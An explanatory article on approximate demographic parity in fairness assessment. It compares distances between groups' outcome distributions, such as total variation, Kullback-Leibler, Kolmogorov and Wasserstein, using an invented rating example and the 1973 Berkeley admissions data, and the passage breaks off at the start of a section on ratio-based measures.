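# Approximate Parity Between Groups and the Choice of Distance Between Outcome Distributions

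## Parity between groups and what a tolerance adds

Demographic parity, often called statistical parity, is a criterion for judging whether a decision rule, or a model that makes predictions about people, treats groups alike. It holds when every group has the same distribution of outcomes, such as the same share of people who get a loan or the same spread of exam marks or predicted incomes. Statisticians and computer scientists apply it mostly to automated decisions in lending, hiring and criminal justice, but it also applies to decisions made without a computer, and the most familiar case concerns a university's graduate admissions in 1973. Hardly anyone insists on exact equality. The approximate version lets the groups' distributions differ by up to a fixed amount, called the tolerance. This requires a numerical measure of the difference between two distributions, called the distance, and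 the choice of distance matters a great deal.

An invented example illustrates the definitions. An employer rates its staff once a year and puts each person in one of five bands, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The group attribute is the characteristic used to divide the staff into groups, such as sex or ethnicity (many papers call it the "sensitive" or "protected" attribute). A group's outcome distribution is the share of its members in each band. The distributions for a reference group, R, and four comparison groups are as follows.

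| Band | R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | .10 | .15 | .20 | .15 | .10 |
| 2 | .20 | .25 | .20 | .15 | .40 |
| 3 | .40 | .35 | .40 | .40 | .20 |
| 4 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .15 | .20 |
| 5 (best) | .10 | .05 | 0 | .15 | .10 |

Demographic parity would need all five columns to match, but none of the comparison groups matches R. Group A has somewhat more people than R in the two lowest bands and fewer in bands 3 and 5. Group B has nobody at the top and twice R's share at the bottom. Group D differs from R only in bands 2 and 3, but by a large amount. Group C has more people than R at both extremes, but its average rating is exactly 3, the same as R's, so a test that compared only averages would pass it. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) sorts fairness criteria into those that compare expected values and those that compare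 whole distributions, and demographic parity is of the second kind.

The same information can be written in two other forms, which make some distances much easier to state. The cumulative distribution function gives, for each band, the share of the group at or below it. For R it runs .10, .30, .70, .90, 1, and for A it runs .15, .40, .75, .95, 1. A's figures are at least as high in every band, so wherever the employer sets a cutoff, at least as large a share of A as of R falls below it. The quantile function gives the outcome at each rank when a group is ordered from its worst rating to its best. The person 35% of the way up is in band 3 in group R and in band 2 in group A. Formally, the quantile at rank u is the lowest outcome at which the cumulative distribution function reaches u. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, compare groups rank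 by rank for models that predict a number. Parity then means that people at the same rank in their own groups get the same prediction.

An outcome distribution does not record who got which outcome, so shuffling the ratings at random among the members of group A leaves column A unchanged. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used examples of this kind in *Fairness Through Awareness* to argue against relying on parity alone. For example, a firm can choose unqualified members of a minority at the same rate as it chooses from the majority, and later point to their poor results as a reason to choose none. Parity for a group also does not guarantee parity for its subsets. Both objections apply to every criterion that compares outcome distributions, with or without a tolerance and whatever distance it uses.

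### Parity among comparable people

A woman who complains that her consulting firm treats her worse than men will usually compare herself with the men in her own position, not with every man on the payroll. She thus implicitly permits the firm to treat different positions differently. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, take this comparison as the general form of a discrimination claim. Conditional parity holds when groups have the same outcome distribution among people with the same value of some stated characteristic, such as job grade. People with the same value form a stratum. Demographic parity is the special case with no such characteristic, so everyone belongs to a single stratum.

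Suppose the employer has a junior and a senior grade. Within each grade, members of R and A have the same distribution: (.20, .30, .30, .20, 0) for juniors and (0, .10, .50, .20, .20) for seniors. Half of R and three quarters of A are junior. Averaging the two distributions in those proportions gives exactly the columns R and A of the table. Conditional parity given grade therefore holds perfectly while demographic parity fails. Whether the employer is at fault for the difference depends on how people become senior.

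Demographic parity can also hold when conditional parity does not. For example, ratings may favor one group among juniors and the other among seniors, and these differences may cancel in the total. Ritov and colleagues conclude that, in general, neither kind of parity implies the other.

### Berkeley, 1973

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 complete applications to its graduate departments, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. It admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), calculated that this was 277 fewer women than equal rates would have produced, far too many to attribute to chance. Since the departments made the decisions, they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall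 of 26 women in all, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, a shortfall of 64.

Women were admitted at a lower rate overall because they had applied in larger proportion to departments that turned away most applicants of either sex. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants in English and 2% of those in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated that if each department had admitted women at its own overall rate, 1,433 women would have been admitted, compared with the 1,493 who actually were.

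*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications. The last column below is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Department | Men applying | Admitted | Women applying | Admitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −5 |
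| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | +3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | +4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | +15 |

Across the six departments combined, women's admission rate is 15 points below men's. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, the rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, a 4-point lead for women. The largest gap within a single department is in department A, where men trail by 20 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the pooled figures would fail because women trail, the reweighted figures would pass, and the department-by-department comparison would fail because men trail. A different distance would not settle this. With only two possible outcomes, any distance depends only on the two admission rates, and the three comparisons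 use different rates, so the conditioning characteristic has to be chosen first.

Choosing which characteristics to condition on is not mainly a statistical decision, because conditioning on a characteristic permits unequal outcomes that go with it. Ritov and colleagues warn that this can defeat the whole criterion. Where neighborhoods are segregated by race, an insurer that sets premiums by zip code can fully satisfy parity given zip code while charging racial groups different premiums on average. Bickel and colleagues thought the admissions committees "seem quite fair on the whole", but they also held that schooling and upbringing had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Conditioning on department hides the effect of that steering.

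The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that some hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. Men and women within a department would then differ in unrecorded ways, and equal admission rates could hide unequal treatment. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the six departments, allowing for such hidden common causes. They found that the data were compatible with no direct effect of sex on admission but did not rule one out, and they called the question of fairness "undecidable" from these records. Conditional parity is therefore best understood as a statement about shares within strata, and explaining those shares requires further assumptions.

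### When the condition is the true outcome

In prediction, an obvious characteristic to condition on is the true outcome. Equalized odds is conditional parity given that outcome. In lending, for example, it requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions among people who repaid their loans, and likewise among people who defaulted. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

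Ritov and colleagues illustrate the difference between demographic parity and equalized odds with an American Civil Liberties Union figure showing that an African American adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as an Anglo American adult to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. This disparity violates demographic parity. If the two groups used cannabis at different rates, a police force that charged every user and nobody else would also violate demographic parity, but it would satisfy equalized odds. We cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the rates differed. Checking equalized odds also requires data on true outcomes, whereas checking demographic parity requires only the decisions. This is one reason Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, choose demographic parity to check whether a model treats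 people differently according to the places they frequent.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending, centered on the same kind of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that in 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black people were much likelier than white people to have a high-risk score, which violates equalized odds. But among people with the same score, Black and white people reoffended at equal rates. This second comparison conditions on the score and compares reoffending. Researchers soon proved that when the groups reoffend at different rates, both equalities can hold only if prediction is perfect. Some scholars doubt that any such statistic captures fairness, and the distances in the rest of this account measure departures from parity, whatever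 its moral weight.

### Equality up to a tolerance

Exact equality is too strict a requirement for real data. If the employer's rule gives two groups of 100 people the same distribution R, their shares in band 3 will still differ by five or six percentage points on average, by chance. The more comparisons we make, the more likely we are to find a large difference by chance. Bickel and colleagues examined 85 departments at Berkeley. Taken alone, the result in the department with the strongest bias against women would arise by chance only 69 times in 100,000. But the probability that at least one of the 85 would look that bad by chance was about 57 in 1,000.

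When a model predicts a continuous score, such as income to the cent, two groups will practically never have exactly the same distribution of predictions, even if their distributions are very close. Exact parity can also make predictions less accurate, as Wang and colleagues stress. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) note in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that people often don't require an exact match.

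Ritov and colleagues define the approximate criterion, which they call ε-conditional parity, as follows. Write L(x | a, z) for the outcome distribution of group a in stratum z, and d for the distance. Then the requirement is

max over all pairs a, a′ of d( L(x | a, z), L(x | a′, z) ) ≤ ε.

Among people who share the characteristic z, the distance d between the outcome distributions of any two groups must be no greater than epsilon. Parity given the characteristic as a whole requires this in every stratum. If epsilon is zero and d is zero only for identical distributions, the definition reduces to exact conditional parity. Ritov and colleagues require little of d beyond symmetry and a value of zero for identical distributions.

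Each stratum has to pass by itself, because opposite biases can cancel when they are added together. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits 250 men and 50 women, which is 50 fewer women than equal admission rates would give. Social warfare receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits 200 women and no men, which is 50 more women than equal rates would give. The total bias is therefore zero, even though the admission rates for men and women differ by about 38 percentage points in machismatics and 44 in social warfare, and no sensible tolerance would allow either gap.

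### A first distance

The simplest distance to compute is total variation. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all outcomes, of |P(outcome) − Q(outcome)|.

For R and A, the absolute differences in the five bands are .05, .05, .05, 0 and .05. They add up to .20, and total variation is half of that, .10. The sum is halved because a group with a larger share in some bands must have a smaller share in others, so the sum counts every discrepancy twice. With only two outcomes, total variation is the difference between the two rates, which is .15 for the six Berkeley departments pooled.

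Dwork and colleagues stated approximate parity in this distance some years before the general definition appeared. They said a rule satisfies statistical parity between two groups "up to bias ε" if the total variation between the groups' outcome distributions is at most ε. They also pointed out that, for any set of outcomes, the two groups' probabilities of receiving an outcome in that set then differ by at most ε. If the employer sends everyone in bands 1 and 2 on a training course, 40% of A and 30% of R will go, a gap of .10. If it pays a bonus to bands 4 and 5, the gap is .05. No selection of bands produces a gap above .10.

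They claim a second guarantee, that once an outcome in the set is known, the probabilities of belonging to one group or the other also differ by at most ε. This holds for exact parity between groups of equal size, but it can fail when the tolerance is positive. Suppose groups R and A are equally large, and band 5 holds 10% of R and 5% of A. Two thirds of the people in band 5 then come from R and one third from A, a difference of .33 when the claimed limit is .10. Total variation can be small even when the relative difference in a rare outcome is large, and the rare outcome may well be the one people care about.

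Total variation also shows why the definition covers all pairs. A and C are each .10 from R, so an employer that compared each group only with the reference group would pass both at a tolerance of .10. But the distance between A and C is .15, so that pair fails. Wang and colleagues also put a bound on every pair. They mention alternatives, including comparing each group with the whole population and averaging over the pairs, but an average can look acceptable even when one pair is far apart.

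Anyone who wants to apply the criterion must therefore decide whether to compare final decisions or the scores behind them, and whether to compare them among everyone or within strata, and which strata. They must also choose a distance. Makhlouf and colleagues give two common ways to relax parity for a yes-or-no decision, a limit on the difference between the rates and a limit on their ratio. Berkeley's campus-wide admission rates differ by just under .10, which would pass at a tolerance of that size, but their ratio is .78, which would fail the 80% rule that Makhlouf and colleagues link to US disparate impact law. The next decisions are how large the tolerance should be and how to measure the distance from the available sample, which may be small. Department B had 25 female applicants, so a single admission changes the women's rate there by four points. If the measured distance is too large,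 one must also decide whether to reduce it by training the model differently or by adjusting its scores afterwards, and how much accuracy to give up.

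## What a distance between outcome distributions must satisfy

Ritov and colleagues call the d in their definition a metric, but in a footnote they require only three things of it. The distance from P to Q must equal the distance from Q to P, no distance may be negative, and the distance from any distribution to itself must be zero:

d(P, Q) = d(Q, P), d(P, Q) ≥ 0, d(P, P) = 0.

These conditions exclude very little. A rule that returns 0 for every pair of distributions meets all three, and every employer would satisfy approximate parity under it. A more realistic candidate, the absolute difference between the groups' means, also meets them. It gives 0 for R and C, which have equal means but different distributions.

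Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for distances that also obey the triangle inequality and are zero only for equal distributions. Anyone who applies a parity criterion also has reason to care what happens to the distance when a later decision uses the outcomes, when two groups merge, and when the units of the outcomes change.

### Zero only for equal distributions

A distance separates distributions if it is zero only when they are equal. Without separation, a tolerance of zero does not guarantee parity. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. One group has five people with predicted probabilities of .4, .4, .4, .4 and .9, and the other has six people who all have .5. Both groups average .5. A firm that accepts everyone at .5 or above takes one person from the first group and everyone from the second. If it raises the cut-off to .6, it still takes one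 person from the first group but nobody from the second. The disparity changes direction with the cut-off, even though the difference in means is zero.

The same thing can happen with real data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict who has a high income using Adult, a widely used set of US census records, then trained it again with a penalty for unfairness between men and women. The penalty cut the difference between the sexes' mean predictions from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points. But the gap between the shares of men and women classed as high earners fell only from 21.8 to 15.6 points, and the total variation between the two distributions of predictions from .49 to .40. Someone who looked only at the means would think the problem was almost solved.

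Many distances are integral probability metrics, which compare averages. Each uses a collection of functions that turn an outcome into a number, averages every function within each group, and takes the largest difference between the groups. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) point out in *Metrizing Fairness* that any such measure is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but that it separates distributions only if the collection is rich enough. The difference in means uses only one function, the outcome itself, which is not enough. The Kolmogorov distance uses one function for each band, equal to 1 at or below the band and 0 above it. The largest difference is then the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, which is zero only if they coincide.

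*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists the Kolmogorov distance, total variation and the Wasserstein distance as measures of "strong" demographic parity, which means parity of the scores themselves and not only of the decisions at one cut-off. All three are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so they define perfect parity in the same way, as Rychener and colleagues say of the common integral probability metrics generally. They differ only in the distance they assign to two unequal distributions.

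### Covariance as a stand-in

People used the difference in means despite its weakness, mostly because it is easy to optimize. A typical classifier computes a score for each person and accepts those with a score above zero. The acceptance rate stays flat as a score rises and then jumps when the score crosses zero, so it can't guide a training method that works by small adjustments. Researchers therefore replaced it with smoother measures, and a popular one was the covariance between group membership and the score.

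Covariance itself is not the weak point. With two groups, where p is the share of people who belong to the first,

gap in acceptance rates = covariance of membership and decision ÷ p(1 − p),

and this is exact. The approximation comes from replacing the decision with the score. The same formula then gives the difference in mean scores, with all the faults of that measure. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what those faults do to a trained model. If we add a constant to everyone's score, the covariance does not change at all, but the decisions can change a great deal, because adding a constant amounts to moving the cut-off. A classifier can thus satisfy the constraint perfectly and be very unfair, and shifting it up or down can make it fairer or less fair without the constraint registering any difference.

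Lohaus and colleagues also found that the constraint had almost no effect on complex models. On a sample of 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, tightening it reduced the real gap only when they forced the model to stay simple. A flexible model can satisfy a constraint on the mean by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which leaves nearly all decisions unchanged. They also examined more elaborate substitutes, including one that brackets the true gap between an upper and a lower bound. On their illustrative data, that method had no solution when the limit in both directions was 1.13 or less, although a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. Their own method trains with a smooth penalty, measures the actual gap after each run, and adjusts the penalty's weight until the gap is close to zero.

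Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced much of the trouble to people whose scores lie far from the cut-off. Such a person counts once when decisions are tallied, but in proportion to their score when scores are averaged, as with the lone .9 in Han's example. Yao and colleagues proposed an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1, so that no score can count for much more than a decision does, and proved a limit on the remaining error.

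The older stand-in is still in use, though people now tend to be more careful about what they claim for it. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalizes differences in mean scores because the penalty is convex, but states that equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates and that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap. *FairSplit* (2026) proves that the gap between groups' mean outputs is at most a constant times the square root of a kernel-based measure of dependence. The constant depends on the smallest groups. It is about 2.8 for two equal groups and about 7.9 for groups of 10% and 90%, so the guarantee is weakest when a minority is small. The bound applies to decision rates only if the output is the decision itself. In clustering, *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) uses a covariance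 that matches the subgroup gap exactly, which fits the formula above. But in its experiments, versions with hard, all-or-nothing cluster assignments often failed to reduce the gap, while versions with softer assignments brought it close to zero.

### Symmetry and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The best-known measure that violates Ritov's conditions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is common throughout statistics and machine learning. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

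KL(P, Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome) × log( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ),

with natural logarithms, and with outcomes that P never produces counting as zero. It has a concrete meaning. Suppose you see the rating of someone from group P and want to know whether they belong to P or Q. The divergence is the average strength of the evidence for P that the rating provides.

The divergence is 0.0376 from R to A and 0.0352 from A to R, so an employer with a tolerance of 0.036 would pass or fail depending on which group it wrote first. The asymmetry is much worse between R and B, where the divergence is 0.139 from B to R but infinite from R to B. It is finite from B to R because every rating that occurs in B also occurs in R. It is infinite from R to B because some people in R have a rating of 5 and nobody in B does, so a single 5 proves that its holder is not in B. It would still be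 infinite if only one person in a million in R had a 5.

When there is a natural reference group, the employer could fix the direction, but B would still fail at any tolerance if the employer chose the direction in which the divergence is infinite. With several groups and no natural reference, we need a symmetric measure. Averaging the two directions gives 0.0364 for R and A but remains infinite for R and B. Analysts often remove the infinity by giving the empty band a small share, but the result then depends mainly on the size of that share. If we move 1% of group B from band 1 to band 5, the divergence from R to B is 0.17. If we move 0.1%, it is 0.39, and if we move 0.01%, it is 0.62.

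The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a better repair. It averages the two distributions, computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each distribution to that average, and takes the mean of the two results. The average distribution includes every outcome that either group can get, so the result is always finite, and it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is 0.009 between R and A and 0.043 between R and B. These figures are harder to explain to an employer than a difference in shares, which may be why approximate parity criteria more often use other distances.

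### The triangle inequality

A distance satisfies the triangle inequality if going from P to Q through any third distribution M is never shorter than going directly: d(P, Q) ≤ d(P, M) + d(M, Q). If three groups have selection rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, the gaps between neighbors are .10 each and the gap between the extremes is .20, exactly their sum, so the inequality holds. Squaring the gaps, as people often do to make a penalty smooth, violates it, because the extremes are then .04 apart while the gaps between neighbors add up to only .02.

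Rychener and colleagues give a general version of this. The Cramér distance, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distribution functions, can break the triangle inequality. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the squared gap in rates. The Kullback-Leibler divergence breaks the inequality for the same three groups (0.020 and 0.020 for the neighbors, 0.081 for the extremes), and so does the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Taking the square root restores the inequality for both the Cramér distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the tolerance must be restated as well, because a tolerance of 0.01 on the squared gap is a tolerance of 0.10 on the gap.

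The triangle inequality matters most when there are many groups and comparing every pair is awkward. Ten groups make 45 pairs but need only ten comparisons with a common center. If every group lies within ε of the center, any two groups lie within 2ε of each other, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances to the center. To guarantee that every pair is within ε, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping each group within ε/2 of a weighted average of the groups' quantile functions. With a squared distance, the bound becomes ε/4.

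The half-radius rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the group with the 40% rate has 80% of the people, and the groups with the 50% and 60% rates have 10% each. No two groups differ by more than .20, but the overall rate is 43%, so the group at 60% is .17 above it and falls outside a radius of .10.

### Merging groups

Analysts often merge small groups to get a usable sample. Groups A and C each have a total variation of .10 from R. Equal numbers of A and C together have the distribution (.15, .20, .375, .175, .10), which is only .05 from R, because A's shortage at the top cancels C's surplus. Dwork and colleagues note the general fact, which is that total variation is convex. If a merged group consists of a share α of P and a share β of Q, then

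TV(αP + βQ, R) ≤ α TV(P, R) + β TV(Q, R).

Merging groups therefore cannot create a disparity, although it may conceal one. For a pass-or-fail criterion, it is enough that the merged group is never farther from R than the farther of its two parts. The maximum log-ratio is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. It meets this weaker condition, although it is not convex.

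Some plausible measures fail even that. Suppose an employer compares groups only by the standard deviation of their ratings. If everyone in R is in band 3, everyone in one small group is in band 2 and everyone in another is in band 4, all three standard deviations are 0 and both small groups pass. Merged in equal numbers, the two small groups have a standard deviation of 1, so whether the employer passes depends on whether it lists them separately or together.

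Convexity also links conditional parity within strata to parity overall. If two groups are within ε in total variation in every job grade, and are spread across the grades in the same proportions, then they are within ε overall. If the proportions differ, this can fail, as the earlier example of junior and senior grades shows.

### Combining several groups into one number

Ritov's definition takes the largest distance over all pairs of groups, but other rules are possible. The table shows the results of four rules for the five groups of the running example, with total variation as the distance. The first column of figures is for groups of equal size. In the second, R makes up 60% of the staff and the other groups 10% each.

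| Rule | Equal sizes | R has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between any pair | .30 | .30 |
| Largest distance from a group to the whole staff | .19 | .195 |
| Average over the ten pairs | .17 | .17 |
| Average distance to the whole staff, weighted by group size | .11 | .07 |

At a tolerance of .20, the employer fails on the largest distance between pairs, because of B with D and C with D, and passes on every other measure. The largest distance to the whole is at most the largest distance between pairs, since the whole is a mixture of the groups and total variation is convex, and at least half of it, by the triangle inequality. A regulator that limits the distance to the whole and one that limits the distance between pairs are therefore applying much the same criterion, provided each knows that its tolerance means something different. With just two groups, each group's distance to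 the whole is exactly the distance between the groups times the other group's share, so for a minority of 10% it is nine tenths of the distance between the groups, and for the majority it is one tenth.

The weighted average, by contrast, fell from .11 to .07 because R grew, although nobody's chance of any rating changed. A small group can be treated very badly without changing the average much. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) proposes eight desirable properties for a group fairness measure, one of which is that the spread of its possible values should not depend on the ratio of group sizes. Weighting does have an advantage, since figures for small groups are the least reliable and the largest distance between any pair of groups tends to involve them.

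Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, add the objection that the largest gap between any two groups ignores every group in between. Four groups with selection rates of 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% have the same largest gap as four with 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%. Sheng, Zhang and Diao propose using measures of inequality instead, such as the Gini index, which economists apply to incomes. This index averages the differences over all pairs and divides by twice the mean, which gives .075 for the first set of rates and .10 for the second.

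Because the index divides by the mean, however, rates of 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% also have an index of .075, though the extremes are only two points apart. Sheng and colleagues regard this sensitivity to relative differences as an advantage, and for a scarce benefit it may well be one. But if the same decisions are described by their rejection rates, 94% to 96%, the index is .004. Anyone setting a tolerance on the index would therefore have to specify whether it applies to acceptances or rejections, which is unnecessary for a plain difference.

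For a legal or regulatory criterion, the largest distance between any two groups seems the safest default. It protects the smallest group as much as the largest, and improvements elsewhere cannot offset a large distance between one pair. An index of inequality is more useful for tracking progress across many groups over time.

### Decisions that use the outcome

Outcomes usually feed into later decisions. An employer uses ratings to decide who gets a bonus, and a judge uses risk scores to help decide who gets bail. Any later step that uses only the outcome is post-processing, and a distance is much more useful if post-processing cannot increase it.

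Under exact parity, two groups have the same distribution of x, and therefore of any function of x, as Ritov and colleagues observe. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) applies this to the internal representation from which a model computes its predictions. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do all scores and decisions that depend on it alone. If parity holds only within a positive tolerance, whether it carries over to functions of x depends on the distance.

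Applying the same later step to both groups' outcomes cannot increase the total variation between their distributions. Let P and Q be the two groups' distributions of original outcomes, let f be the later step, and let S be any set of final results. A person's final result is in S exactly when their original outcome is in the set of outcomes that f sends to S. Each group's probability of a final result in S is therefore its probability of an original outcome in that set, and the two groups' probabilities differ by at most the total variation between P and Q. Since this is true of every S, the total variation between the final results is no larger.

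The later step may also involve chance, such as a lottery among people with the same rating. Let K(b | a) be the probability that outcome a leads to result b. The total variation between the final results is

½ Σ_b | Σ_a K(b | a) (P(a) − Q(a)) | ≤ ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)| Σ_b K(b | a) = TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the last step holds because the probabilities K(b | a) add up to 1 for each a. Dwork and colleagues state the same property for the maximum log-ratio.

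Other distances give weaker guarantees. Equal means guarantee nothing about the results of applying a cut-off, as Han's example showed. The Kolmogorov distance between R and C is .05, so no single cut-off can produce a larger gap between the groups. But if the employer invites everyone in band 1 or band 5 to interview, it invites 20% of R and 30% of C. The Wasserstein distance is small when two groups' scores are close, but a cut-off between those scores can still separate the groups completely.

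The proof assumes that the later step is the same for every group. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, studied what happens if a judge sees a defendant's group as well as the risk score. They measured fairness by the maximum log-ratio among people with the same true outcome, partly because post-processing cannot increase this distance. They proved that the tool can seldom treat the groups nearly alike in this sense and also leave a rational judge little to gain by considering the group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending, it can do both only if the groups reoffend at nearly the same rate or the available information perfectly distinguishes reoffenders from others. The guarantee therefore covers a judge who uses only the score, but a judge who wants accurate decisions will usually have a reason to consider the group too.

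### Units

If the employer rescales its ratings from 1–5 to 20–100, the total variation between R and A is still .10, because it depends only on the share of each group in each band. The Wasserstein distance W1, the average distance that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other, changes from .25 of a band to 5 points. Uneven rescaling can even create a difference in means where there was none. R and C have the same mean rating, but if bands 1 to 5 earn raises of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 percent, R's mean raise is 2.6% and C's is 2.9%.

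Han and colleagues hold that a measure of parity should not change under any invertible rescaling of the predictions. That seems too strict. One of the two measures they propose, the area between the cumulative distribution functions, lacks this property. People outside statistics can also argue about a tolerance stated in the outcome's units, such as $500 of salary or two weeks of a prison sentence. The danger is carrying a tolerance from one scale to another without converting it.

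A distance can have every property discussed so far and still be useless for measuring approximate parity. Let d be 0 if two distributions are equal and 1 if they differ at all. This is a metric, it never increases under post-processing, merging two groups that pass gives a group that passes, and it does not depend on the outcome's units. But any tolerance below 1 requires exact parity, and a tolerance of 1 allows any disparity. Approximate parity needs a distance that also grows gradually as the groups' distributions move apart. Even when a distance has the properties below, we still need to check which disparities it assigns small values.

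| Distance | Zero only if equal | Symmetric | Triangle inequality | Cannot grow under post-processing | Merging two passing groups gives a pass | Same in any units | Finite for R and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kolmogorov | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the step keeps the order of outcomes | Yes | Yes, if the order stays the same | Yes |
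| Maximum log-ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kullback-Leibler | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from B to R |
| Jensen-Shannon | Yes | Yes | Only its square root | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cramér | Yes | Yes | Only its square root | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasserstein (W1, W2, W-infinity) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

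## Distances that compare probabilities

Groups A, B and C each have a total variation of .10 from R, but they differ from R in different ways. In B, a tenth of the group is in band 1 instead of band 5. In C, people have moved from bands 2 and 4 to the two extremes. Total variation depends only on the probability of each band in each group, so it would stay the same if the employer renumbered the bands in any order. The same is true of the maximum log-ratio and the information-theoretic measures. The Kolmogorov distance depends on the order of the bands, but not on how far apart they are.

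### What total variation tolerates

A tolerance of .10 limits the gap for any set of outcomes to 10 points. The gap is always largest for the set of all the outcomes that are more common in one group than in the other. That set is bands 1 and 2 for R and A, band 1 alone for R and B, and bands 1 and 5 for R and C.

The guarantee also applies to averages: if each band has a payment, the groups' mean payments differ by at most the total variation times the range of the payments. In the earlier example, with raises of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 percent, R's mean raise is 2.6% and B's is 1.6%. The gap of one percentage point is exactly a tenth of the ten-point range.

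Total variation is also the smallest share of a group whose outcomes would have to change for parity to hold. To give A or B the same distribution as R, the employer would have to re-rate ten of every hundred people in that group. The distance is therefore .10 for both groups, even though the ten in B would each have to rise four bands and those in A would rise two or three.

The main weakness of total variation is its handling of rare outcomes. Suppose a scholarship goes to 2% of one group and 1% of another. People in the first group are twice as likely to get it, but the total variation is only .01, the same as for rates of 51% and 50%. A tolerance of ε lets a decision-maker entirely deny one group any benefit that the other receives with probability ε or less. For example, group B passes at a tolerance of .10 even though nobody in B reaches the top band and a tenth of R does.

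### The worst gap over all cut-offs

The Kolmogorov distance, which statisticians also call the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is

K(P, Q) = the maximum, over all cut-offs t, of |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|,

where F_P is the cumulative distribution function of group P. The distance is the largest gap in acceptance rates that any single cut-off could produce. It never exceeds total variation, because "everyone at or below t" is one of the sets that total variation covers. From R, it is .10 for A and B, .05 for C and .20 for D.

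Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, chose this distance for models that predict a number, such as a student's first-year grades or a borrower's risk of default. They observe that practitioners often resist tools that hand them a yes or a no, because such tools limit their autonomy, and that scores don't have this drawback. The designer of a score therefore may not know which cut-off people will apply, which is a good reason to limit the gap at all of them. Their criterion is

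| P(score ≥ z | group a) − P(score ≥ z) | ≤ ε_a, for every group a and every cut-off z.

This form of approximate parity limits the distance between each group's outcome distribution and the whole population's, with a separate tolerance ε_a for each group a. Group a's acceptance rate is then within ε_a of the overall rate at any cut-off a lender later picks, so two groups' rates differ by at most the sum of their tolerances. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) still reports this distance for three regression tasks, including predicting counts and quantiles.

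Two cut-offs can double the gap, as when the employer invited bands 1 and 5 to interview. With more complicated sets of outcomes, there is no limit to how many times larger the gap can be. For example, if one group's test scores are spread evenly over the odd numbers from 1 to 100 and another's over the even numbers, the Kolmogorov distance between them is .02, but the total variation is 1, the highest possible value.

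For most purposes the Kolmogorov distance is more sensible here, because the two groups have practically the same results and nobody is likely to hire only people with odd scores. With fine-grained predictions, total variation can be very large even though no plausible decision would show that disparity. But the Kolmogorov distance is no better for rare outcomes, and in the scholarship example it is still .01.

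### Ratios instead of differences

The maximum log-ratio compares probabilities by division:

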